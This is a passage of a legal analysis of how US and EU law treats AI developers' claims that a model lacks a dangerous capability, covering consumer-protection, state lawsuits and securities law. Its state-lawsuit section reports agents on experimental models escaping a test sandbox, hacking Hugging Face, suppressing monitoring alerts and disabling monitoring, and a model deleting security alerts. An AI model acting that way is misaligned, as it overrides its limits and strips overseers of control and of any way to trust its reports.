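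A sensible developer would hand over the 57% result when asked. Its information would then be correct and complete, but it would have to explain why it ignored its own best result when evaluating M and released M without the safeguards its framework required. The Commission could treat either as a breach of the duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

The developer in Case A has a good defence to a charge of supplying misleading information, because it reported everything and the AI Office's experts can see how thin the testing was. But if the developer made little effort at elicitation, it probably didn't meet the state-of-the-art standard in Article 55, and the Commission could fine it for that without knowing whether M was below 50%. Case A is therefore considerably riskier for the developer in the EU than under SB 53, which sets no standard for elicitation.

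In Case C, the developer tested M thoroughly and reported what it found, so there was nothing to punish at the time of release. The outsiders' 61% result creates new obligations. The code asks signatories to update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe its justification no longer holds, and the act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date. SB 53 has no comparable duty to correct an old statement. If the Commission later asked for current evidence on M's hacking ability and the developer sent its original report without mentioning the 61% result, the answer would be incomplete and misleading.

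## Consumer-protection law and the duty to have evidence

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to almost anyone who sells anything in the United States, while SB 53 and the EU AI Act apply to a small number of companies. Section 5 outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Customers can't sue under it.

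For about fifty years the FTC has required sellers to have evidence for their factual claims before making them. A seller without that evidence breaks the law even if nobody shows that the claim was false. A developer that says its model cannot do something would therefore gain little by arguing that no one can disprove the claim. The FTC would have more trouble showing that the claim was aimed at consumers and mattered to them, since few people choose a chatbot based on whether it could attack a power grid.

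### Deception without intent

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a seller's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove intent or find a customer who believed the claim. A developer that sincerely thought its model was below a threshold can still have made a deceptive claim under section 5, which has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Accurate text further down the page may not correct a misleading headline, because many readers only glance at the headline.

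An omission counts when it makes something the seller did say misleading. Sellers don't have to disclose everything a buyer might like to know.

The defence that "below the threshold" was only a developer's professional opinion looks weak. The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if consumers understand their source and limits, but it does pursue opinions that the speaker doesn't honestly hold, that misstate their own basis, or that listeners reasonably take as fact. A developer also knows its own model better than anyone, and the FTC generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact because consumers are entitled to rely on experts.

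### The reasonable-basis doctrine

The rule about evidence goes back to a 1972 decision on Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn remedy, in which the FTC held that making a factual product claim without a reasonable basis was an unfair practice. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011), the FTC held in 1974 that the same conduct was also deceptive, and by 1977 considered it "well-established" that anyone making a product claim also represents that the claim is more than "mere surmise or wishful thinking".

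The FTC (1984) restated the doctrine in a policy statement on advertising substantiation. It reasoned that an objective claim also implies that the seller has evidence for it. Someone who reads "M is below our cyber threshold" will assume that the developer has good grounds for writing it, and would give the sentence less weight if they learned that the developer lacked them. Without those grounds, the reader has a false belief about the developer's evidence, even if M is below the threshold.

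The FTC then has to establish what evidence the developer held when it published, and whether that evidence was enough. It doesn't have to work out how M would perform with better tools or in a real attack.

The doctrine covers only objective claims, such as "M is below 50%." "M is a responsible model" might pass as puffery, which the FTC mostly ignores because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. A claim that uses a vague threshold, like OpenAI's definition of Critical for cybersecurity, falls between the two. But a developer that tests a model and then reports that it is below such a threshold is at least telling readers that tests can provide evidence of this.

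How much evidence a seller needs depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable. If a developer claims that a model cannot do something, the consequences of an error could be enormous, although most of the victims might not be customers. The cost factor favours the developer if better elicitation would take months of skilled work, but not if testers only had to turn on features that the company already sells. Experts have not agreed on how much evidence is reasonable, but a witness could cite the elicitation standard in the EU's code of practice.

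A developer can't make up for missing evidence by testing after it publishes a claim. If it published in May with hardly any testing, and careful work in July put M at 35%, it would still have violated section 5 in May. But the FTC says that suing over a claim that has turned out to be true is often inappropriate, so it probably wouldn't sue the developer.

### When a claim cites tests

An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have at least the evidence it claims to have. Preston's *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising* distinguishes misrepresenting a cited test as proof from lacking a reasonable basis for a claim.

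The stricter rule matters because developers nearly always cite tests. A developer that reports a score of 38% in a system card and concludes that M is below the threshold is telling readers that a test supports the conclusion. It needs a test that does support it, and some reason to think that its testers brought out what M can do. This applies even if the developer never used the word "prove". The FTC found that many advertisements for the painkiller Anacin gave the impression of proven superiority even though they generally avoided the word "established". A system card with two hundred pages of graphs could easily give a similar impression.

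Developers can also use this rule to protect themselves. A developer that writes "M scored 38% without tools, and we haven't tried anything stronger" has claimed little and needs little evidence, unless it puts a more confident sentence at the top of the document.

Safety claims usually call for stronger evidence. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, says they generally need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". In a 1972 case about the tyre maker Firestone, the FTC wrote that it had required "scrupulous accuracy" on safety. These rules developed for products that might hurt their users. A claim that M can't help someone attack a third party seems to deserve at least as much care, but the FTC would have to argue for extending the rules to cover it.

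### Workado's 98.3%

The FTC applied the doctrine to an AI product in its August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, at $49 a month for unlimited use, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models.

Students in Norway had trained the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. According to the FTC, Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text but promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. Workado never tested the model under the conditions in which its customers would use it. On a mixture of human and AI-written non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%. The model recognised AI-written text of that kind only 53.2% of the time, little better than chance.

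The FTC alleged that the claim was "false or misleading, or was not substantiated", so it could rely on either ground. Workado settled, and the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes nine provisions, none of which requires a payment. The order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, and post a description of it online within a day of making the claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

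Workado's central mistake was to quote a real score from conditions that its customers didn't share. A developer could easily make the same mistake with a dangerous-capability test by testing a bare model and then selling it with code execution and retained reasoning. The objection applies equally whether the score is too low or too high.

Other parts of the case apply less well here. Customers bought Workado's product for its accuracy, so the FTC could easily show that accuracy mattered to them, but M's customers aren't paying for a low hacking score. The FTC also had the unfavourable numbers because the students had posted them online, whereas in Case B the 57% is in the developer's own records. Finally, Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning.

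### The FTC's current policy on AI

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose features included drafting customer reviews. A 2024 settlement with the FTC required it to stop offering that feature. The agency later reopened the settlement order and set it aside, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (December 2025).

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed them to revisit orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". They also concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. It alleged that customers might use the tool to deceive people, but not that anyone had published a fake review.

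This reasoning doesn't help a developer accused of misleadingly claiming that its model can't do something. The case against Rytr was about what other people might do with its product, and the commissioners wrote in the same order that companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" should be held accountable. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta describes the policy similarly to his podcast's business audience. The commissioners presumably had exaggerated capabilities in mind, but a developer that understates a capability also misdescribes its product.

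In July 2026 the FTC published for comment a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026), which concerns companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. The draft relies heavily on implied promises it attributes to AI companies, and Sayyed (2026) objected in comments to the agency that this goes beyond the 1983 statement. That objection matters less for inability claims, which developers usually make expressly.

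According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), an AI system's honest errors wouldn't violate section 5 under the FTC's draft policy statement, but a company could violate it by understating how often the system makes them. By analogy, a developer might be liable for overstating how sure it is that a model lacks some ability. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC had not finalised the statement when PYMNTS later published *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*.

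The draft also suggests that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws, and uses Colorado's as its example. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, had argued in March that state deception laws remain valid unless they cannot coexist with federal law. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly thinks implied pre-emption fits poorly with the FTC Act. A state law against misleading claims that a model can't do something wouldn't require anything that section 5 forbids, so a conflict seems unlikely.

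FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that the United States should use its existing legal tools on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. Discussing harm done by AI agents, he suggested that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

### Is a system card addressed to consumers?

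A system card is long and technical, and seems to be written mostly for researchers, officials and journalists, so it doesn't look much like an advertisement. Large developers also publish risk results partly because SB 53 requires it. A developer could argue that the card is a contribution to scientific debate, which would also give it stronger protection under the First Amendment.

The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds made a similar argument in the 1980s. It had suggested in a newspaper piece that a large government-funded study cast doubt on the link between smoking and heart disease. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case, ruling that the piece was an editorial, but the commissioners revived it in 1988. The FTC (2016) says it traditionally uses the factors from that decision to judge whether speech is commercial, including whether the message refers to a specific product, whether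 it describes the product's attributes, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

A system card is a borderline case under those factors. It names one product, describes what that product can do and usually comes out the day the product goes on sale. But it isn't paid advertising, and much of it would discourage buyers.

California's Supreme Court took a fairly broad view of commercial speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to universities. The court held that these could be commercial speech because Nike was making factual statements about its own business to an audience that included buyers. A system card for a commercial AI model might qualify for the same reason.

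The FTC could avoid most of this argument by challenging claims in launch announcements, on product pages or in sales talks with companies instead of in system cards. Developers repeat the cards' conclusions in all three, and would find it much harder to argue that these are meant for scientists.

The document in which a claim appears also affects how readers interpret it. The FTC judges a message aimed at specialists by what they know, as with drug advertisements for doctors. The same words could therefore mislead on a product page but not in a system card written for specialists.

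### Would catastrophic risk change what anyone buys?

The FTC starts with an advantage in proving materiality. It presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies don't advertise things customers don't care about. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve safety. It doesn't ask whether buyers' preferences are sensible, so a claim would be material if it mattered to people who prefer not to give money to a company whose product could help with a massacre.

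But the developer can rebut the presumption, and it has a decent argument because the danger from M falls almost entirely on people other than the customer. M's ability to break into a water utility doesn't make a subscriber who uses it to fix spreadsheets any less safe. Worse for the FTC, a higher hacking score often means a better programming tool. A customer who learned that M had really scored 57% might be pleased to have got more than the developer promised, whereas victims of false advertising usually get less.

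The FTC would do better to focus on business customers. The agency doesn't only protect household shoppers, since Workado's customers included marketers and advertisers. A bank that gives M access to its network would want to know whether M can attack networks. A company that builds its own product on M may have to give its insurers or regulators an assessment of the risks. Surveys and procurement questionnaires could show that such buyers ask about dangerous capabilities.

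Developers' own marketing could also count against them. A company that wins customers by presenting itself as careful about catastrophic risk will struggle to argue that customers don't care about that risk.

### California's consumer statutes

California has two broad laws of its own. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The False Advertising Law prohibits statements made to sell something if the seller knew or should have known they were untrue or misleading. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation under each law.

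A penalty of $2,500 per violation is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but courts can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for marketing its pelvic mesh implants with materials that played down serious risks. The court counted individual communications with doctors and patients as violations. If a court counted one violation for each customer to whom a developer sent a misleading announcement about M, penalties of $2,500 each for 400 customers would total $1 million.

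Under section 17508 of the Business and Professions Code, these officials can also demand the evidence behind a factual advertising claim, if they ask within a year of the claim's last appearance. If the company doesn't substantiate the claim, they can ask a court to stop or change it, and can tell the public what is wrong with it. The officials must still prove a violation, so section 17508 is a weaker tool than the FTC's doctrine, which treats making a claim without evidence as a violation in itself.

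Private plaintiffs don't have this power. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a campaign group argued that a maker of homeopathic remedies should have to prove that its products worked. A California appeals court refused because the legislature had given the power to demand substantiation only to public officials, a limit the court thought protected advertisers from harassment. Private plaintiffs must therefore prove that a claim is false or misleading, and a federal appeals court followed the same rule in *Kwan v. SanMedica* (2017). A customer who shows only that M's developer did too little testing will lose.

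SB 53 may give customers a way around this. The "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of another statute, even one that creates no right to sue. A customer could therefore argue that a misleading statement about catastrophic risk violated SB 53 and was an unlawful business practice. The developer would answer that the legislature reserved enforcement to the Attorney General. But SB 53 reserves the civil penalty to him and leaves remedies under other laws in place. A private plaintiff wouldn't be seeking that penalty, so the customer has the stronger argument, at least until a court rules on it.

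This route is still narrow because the customer must have lost money as a result of the claim, for example by paying for a subscription they would not otherwise have bought. That again raises the doubt about whether catastrophic risk affects purchases. The customer would also have to deal with SB 53's good-faith exception. A customer who won would get an order against the developer and perhaps a refund, but no damages.

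The same theory might be more useful to public officials, because it could reach smaller frontier developers, which SB 53's penalties don't cover. A district attorney could treat a smaller developer's misstatement as an unlawful business practice and seek up to $2,500 per violation without showing that anyone lost money.

### The EU's power to demand proof

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) goes further than section 17508. Under Article 12, national courts or authorities must be able to require a trader to prove that its factual claims are accurate, where that seems appropriate in the circumstances. They may treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader provides no evidence or too little.

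Under the FTC's doctrine, making a claim without evidence is itself deceptive. Article 12 of the directive instead lets an authority assume the claim is false if the developer can't show why its testing was adequate. The directive covers only practices directly connected with selling to consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. An authority must also find that the claim was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The best US argument for materiality, that business customers care about these risks, is therefore unavailable under the directive.

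| Who is acting | If nobody can establish what M is capable of |
|---|---|
| FTC | Can win by showing that the developer lacked a reasonable basis |
| California officials | Can demand the evidence, but must prove a violation to get a penalty |
| Private plaintiffs in California | Lose, unless they can show that the claim was misleading in some other way |
| National authorities in the EU | Can demand the evidence and treat the claim as inaccurate if it falls short |

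### Cases A, B and C under consumer law

Suppose M's developer repeats "below our cyber threshold" on M's sales page, and a court accepts that the claim is material.

The developer in Case B would probably lose against the FTC. It had to have a reasonable basis for its claim and rely on it, and it can't reasonably rely on 38% when its own engineers got 57% with better tools. Omitting the 57% result also makes the 38% figure misleading. Under section 5, unlike SB 53, the system card's writers not knowing about the run is clearly no defence. The developer's best answer is that the run was invalid, and it would need records to support that. Private plaintiffs could also win, since the log shows that the claim was misleading, but they would first have to learn that the log exists.

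The reasonable-basis doctrine makes the most difference in Case A. The FTC needn't show that M was above 50%. It can argue that limited testing doesn't support an unqualified statement about a dangerous capability, and details in the system card won't correct a confident claim on a sales page. The FTC should win if the developer tested M with weaker settings than its customers get. If the testing only fell short of the best practice of the time, the result would depend on expert testimony. A California official could demand the evidence and try to have the claim changed. A private plaintiff would have no proof that M was above the threshold and would probably lose under *King Bio*.

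In Case C the developer had a reasonable basis for its original claim, so the FTC couldn't bring a substantiation case, but it could still allege that the claim was false. If reasonable customers took "below the threshold" to cover every possible method, the claim was probably false from the start, and the developer's good faith is no defence. The FTC would have little reason to bring such a harsh case. Private plaintiffs might be more willing to sue, because the public 61% figure gives them the evidence of falsity that *King Bio* requires. That requirement leaves the careful developer in Case C more exposed to private suits than the developer in Case A, which barely tested its model.

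The developer in Case C can reduce this risk by stating that the result reflects the methods available at the time. It should also remove the old claim from its sales page once it learns of the 61%, because it would otherwise be repeating to each new customer a claim for which it no longer has a reasonable basis.

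## Government deception cases against AI developers

The attorneys general of California and Florida each sued OpenAI in 2026, accusing it of deceiving the public and relying largely on their states' general consumer laws. California objects to what OpenAI said about its safeguards, and Florida objects to how it advertised ChatGPT. Neither case centres on a claim that a model was unable to do something, although OpenAI had made such a claim that was closely related to the facts of California's case.

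### California's suit

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the L.A. Times. On 16 November he sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit parent. This was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

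In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public with assurances that:

- it used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products
- it ran experimental tests under strict control
- it monitored its models robustly and watched the tests constantly
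- its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed its public models' safeguards when it trained and experimented with new models, and that it broke its own internal policies. He also says the company "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

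"Ignored" and "missed" describe different faults. If staff saw the signs while the company kept promising constant oversight, OpenAI was in much the same position as the developer in Case B, which had a result that contradicted its public claim. If nobody noticed the signs, the case looks more like Case A, where the developer sounded more confident than its work justified. Bonta probably doesn't have to choose between them, because California's Unfair Competition Law doesn't require proof of intent.

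OpenAI could defend "appropriate safeguards" as a matter of judgement because the phrase is vague. A statement that a sandbox will hold is easier to attack because it is much more specific, and this sandbox failed. But Bonta paraphrases the assurances in his introduction, and OpenAI will presumably insist on its exact words. A company promises less by saying it designs its sandboxes to contain models than by saying they do contain them.

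Bonta also relies on OpenAI's disclosures after the attack, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports two of them. In early October OpenAI revealed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures don't show what OpenAI knew when it gave the earlier assurances. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card is better evidence of that, because in February it described a model deleting security alerts in a simulated network. The card also helps OpenAI a little, since the company published the incident itself.

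The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta's press statement calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly went outside its permitted area might count as a loss of control.

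Bonta says that, apart from that number, OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI companies have found in their own systems. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office.

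Most of this concerns what OpenAI did after July, so it would matter more to a judge deciding what to order than to one deciding whether the earlier assurances were misleading. Being singled out isn't a defence to a deception claim, though the complaint has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. The state could also sue another company that made similar promises and broke them.

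Four advocacy organisations took the broader approach four days before Bonta sued, bringing a case under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders against all five. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property.

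The latest public step in the state's case is a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had ruled on any of the allegations at the time of IBTimes UK's report.

### Why not SB 53?

Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. He argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so it could succeed even if all the company's assurances were accurate.

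The complaint doesn't mention SB 53 in its introduction or in its caption, which cites the laws behind these two claims. That doesn't entirely rule out reliance on SB 53, because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law can cover violations of other statutes. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies would fit SB 53's requirement that a large developer follow its framework, but in the introduction he uses the allegation to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

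Neither the L.A. Times nor the Associated Press explains why Bonta did not sue under SB 53, but the differences between the laws suggest several reasons. Under SB 53, he would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk. He could probably do that for the assurances about sandboxes, since the statute's list of risks includes a model evading its developer's control, but he would also have to show a foreseeable risk on the scale the statute requires. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Finally, it provides for a fine, whereas Bonta seems mainly to want to change how OpenAI works. He has asked for orders requiring monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

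He seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations and held both companies liable for all of them, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance.

Materiality is again in doubt under general consumer law, because many subscribers may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could threaten any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. That gives the public a good reason to care about OpenAI's testing, but more as potential victims than as buyers. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because nuisance law protects the community at large.

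### The inability claim next door

OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model was unable to carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets in cybersecurity testing. OpenAI's agents, some of them running on Sol, later hacked a real company with no human telling them to.

OpenAI would have several arguments that the attack did not prove its claim false. It had limited the claim to its own tests. A more capable, unreleased model also took part in the attack, and OpenAI hasn't said exactly how the models divided the work. IBTimes UK reported that about 700 agents were involved, so the attack may be weak evidence of what a single agent can do. Experts could also disagree about whether Hugging Face counted as a "hardened target".

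The assurance about sandboxes is much easier to test. It contains an implied inability claim, that a model can't escape the sandbox. But Bonta can show that the sandbox failed without measuring the ability of Sol or any other model, because the agents got out, whichever model they were running on. A careful company can also suffer a breakout, so he still has to show that the assurance was misleading when OpenAI gave it. The signs that OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed are important for that reason.

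Bonta writes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he argues from this that the attack was foreseeable. A developer that admits its models are dangerous has less legal exposure over claims about what they can't do, but it will find it harder to argue later that it didn't foresee the danger.

### Florida's suit and the claim against Sam Altman

Florida had sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the chief executive, five and a half months earlier, on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. The state relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer statute like California's. Its ten counts also include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida wants damages, disgorgement of profits, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, four times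 California's figure.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing material from OpenAI's page on parental controls. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while the free version had no age check. Parents could link their accounts to a child's, but nothing required the child to do so. Florida also describes suicides and shootings by people who had been talking to ChatGPT.

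Much of the rest concerns reliability. Florida cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and complains that they don't mention that the chatbot can be wrong. It also quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on data science tasks, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

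Florida cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about world events to show that these claims misled people. That figure covers chatbots in general, so it's weaker evidence than the FTC had against Workado, which came from tests of the model the company was selling. A second study found that people who used AI to diagnose an illness got it wrong as often as people who relied on themselves. This is more relevant to OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for managing health.

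These are claims that a model *can* do something, which are much easier to challenge than claims that it can't. One wrong answer doesn't refute a general claim of reliability, but a high error rate on ordinary tasks might, and outsiders can measure that rate with a regular user account. Florida should also have little trouble showing that reliability matters to customers, since it is a large part of what they pay for.

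Florida bases its case against Altman personally on his role, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment and chose which features went ahead. It calls his conduct reckless and wilful. Florida, too, uses an old warning as evidence of what the speaker knew, quoting a 2015 blog post in which Altman warned that superhuman AI could wipe people out.

The complaint also describes disputes from Altman's earlier career, many taken from a New Yorker article. These might make a judge or jury distrust him, but they don't show that he knew a particular statement about ChatGPT was false. The allegations about his control of the product seem more useful. If a court accepts them, other states could try the same theory against an executive who personally approved an unjustified claim that a model can't do something.

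Other states have since brought cases about harm to users. In October, a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others, according to Reuters. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

### Demands and investigations

In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the coalition is concerned that OpenAI failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly. It also says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, which is misleading if readers take it to mean a public launch. But according to California, the agents were supposed to stay inside OpenAI's research environment.

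Alabama, one of the 15, then went further by issuing a subpoena under section 8-19-9 of its code, which is part of its law on deceptive trade practices. The Alabama Attorney General announced the subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), dated 24 August, alleging a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", which sounds more like an accusation of carelessness than of deception. A state can thus use consumer law to obtain documents before it has identified any false statement.

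The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. The investigation, the states' letter and Alabama's subpoena are not findings that anyone broke the law.

### What the states have challenged

The table sorts the four assurances in California's introduction and the 11 examples in Florida's account of OpenAI's marketing. The counts are rough because California groups several statements together and some of Florida's examples are whole advertising campaigns.

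| Subject of the statement | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of a dangerous capability | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards, monitoring and containment | 4 | 0 |
| General commitment to safety | 0 | 1 |
| Children and teenagers | 0 | 2 |
| Usefulness or reliability | 0 | 8 |

Few of these fit the five kinds of statement that developers make about dangerous capabilities. California's allegations about control and oversight come closest to "we followed our framework", since they concern the developer's own conduct. The sandbox assurance loosely resembles "the model cannot do X". Florida's data science example reports a test result, but one that makes the model look good. Nothing in either group resembles "it is below our threshold" or "we cannot rule X out".

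Both states combined a broad consumer statute with public nuisance, and Florida added negligence and strict liability. This lets them challenge both OpenAI's statements and its conduct in the same case, so they could win even if their claims about the statements fail. However, all of this involves one company, and the suits followed widely reported events, so it is weak evidence of what a regulator would do about a doubtful sentence in a system card that nobody had yet connected to any harm.

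Inability claims may first reach a court as a defence. Suppose M escaped from a test and hacked a hospital, and a state sued its developer for negligence. The developer would probably cite M's 38% score to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In Case C, that is a respectable argument if the attack came before the outsiders published their 61%. In Case A, the state would reply that a developer can't rely on tests it barely ran. In Case B, the defence would give the state a reason to ask for the rest of the developer's test results, including the 57%.

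## Securities law and statements to investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering at $83 a share. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic's statements about its models now reach investors with a great deal of money at stake.

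A dangerous capability is more likely to matter to a shareholder than to a subscriber, because an attack that used it could lower the share price. Securities law therefore avoids part of the materiality problem in consumer law. However, the broader of its two main routes requires a claimant to show scienter, and the narrower one covers only statements in certain documents.

### Two ways to sue

Rule 10b-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, prohibits untrue statements of material fact and half-truths in connection with buying or selling a security. It covers private companies as well as listed ones. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 while still private. The rule applied to what OpenAI told those investors.

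A misleading statement doesn't have to be addressed to investors to fall under securities fraud law. In a 1998 case about the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court in New York held that advertisements in medical journals could be covered, because analysts who value drug companies might use them. A system card could be covered for the same reason.

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Tellabs* (2007), a private plaintiff must plead facts that make an inference of scienter "cogent and at least as compelling" as any innocent explanation. The plaintiff must also prove reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. For shares that trade in an efficient market, courts presume reliance, on the theory that the price reflects the company's public statements. Someone who bought OpenAI shares in a private round would have to prove reliance.

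Like private plaintiffs, the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5, but it does not have to prove reliance or loss. It can also sue under section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which require only negligence.

Section 11 of the same act is narrower but much harsher. It covers the registration statement for a public offering, usually an S-1. If that document contained a material untruth or misleading omission when it took effect, buyers can sue the company without proving fault. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care, so a bank has good reason to ask what is in a developer's test logs.

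| | Rule 10b-5, private plaintiff | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claim must appear | Anywhere, if it would influence investors | In the registration statement |
| Company's state of mind | Plaintiff must prove scienter | Irrelevant |
| Reliance | Required, but courts often presume it | Usually not required |
| Cause of the loss | Plaintiff must prove it | Company can reduce damages by proving another cause |

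Section 11 damages can't exceed the offering price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If they fell to $90, someone who bought at the opening price would lose $21.50 a share but have no Section 11 damages, because $90 is above the $83 offering price. If they fell to $63, the buyers of all 980 million shares in the offering could together claim at most $19.6 billion.

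Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement they challenge, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is easy for people who bought in the offering itself but may be much harder for those who bought on the exchange. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A buyer on the exchange usually can't tell whose share they received.

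### Why a shareholder would care

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely the event is against how large its effect would be.

Anthropic's S-1 is good evidence that dangerous capabilities can affect a developer's finances. The company warned that it may discover some capabilities only after releasing a model, and might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Two customers provide about a fifth of its revenue, so losing either one over an incident would be costly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a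 catastrophic AI incident.

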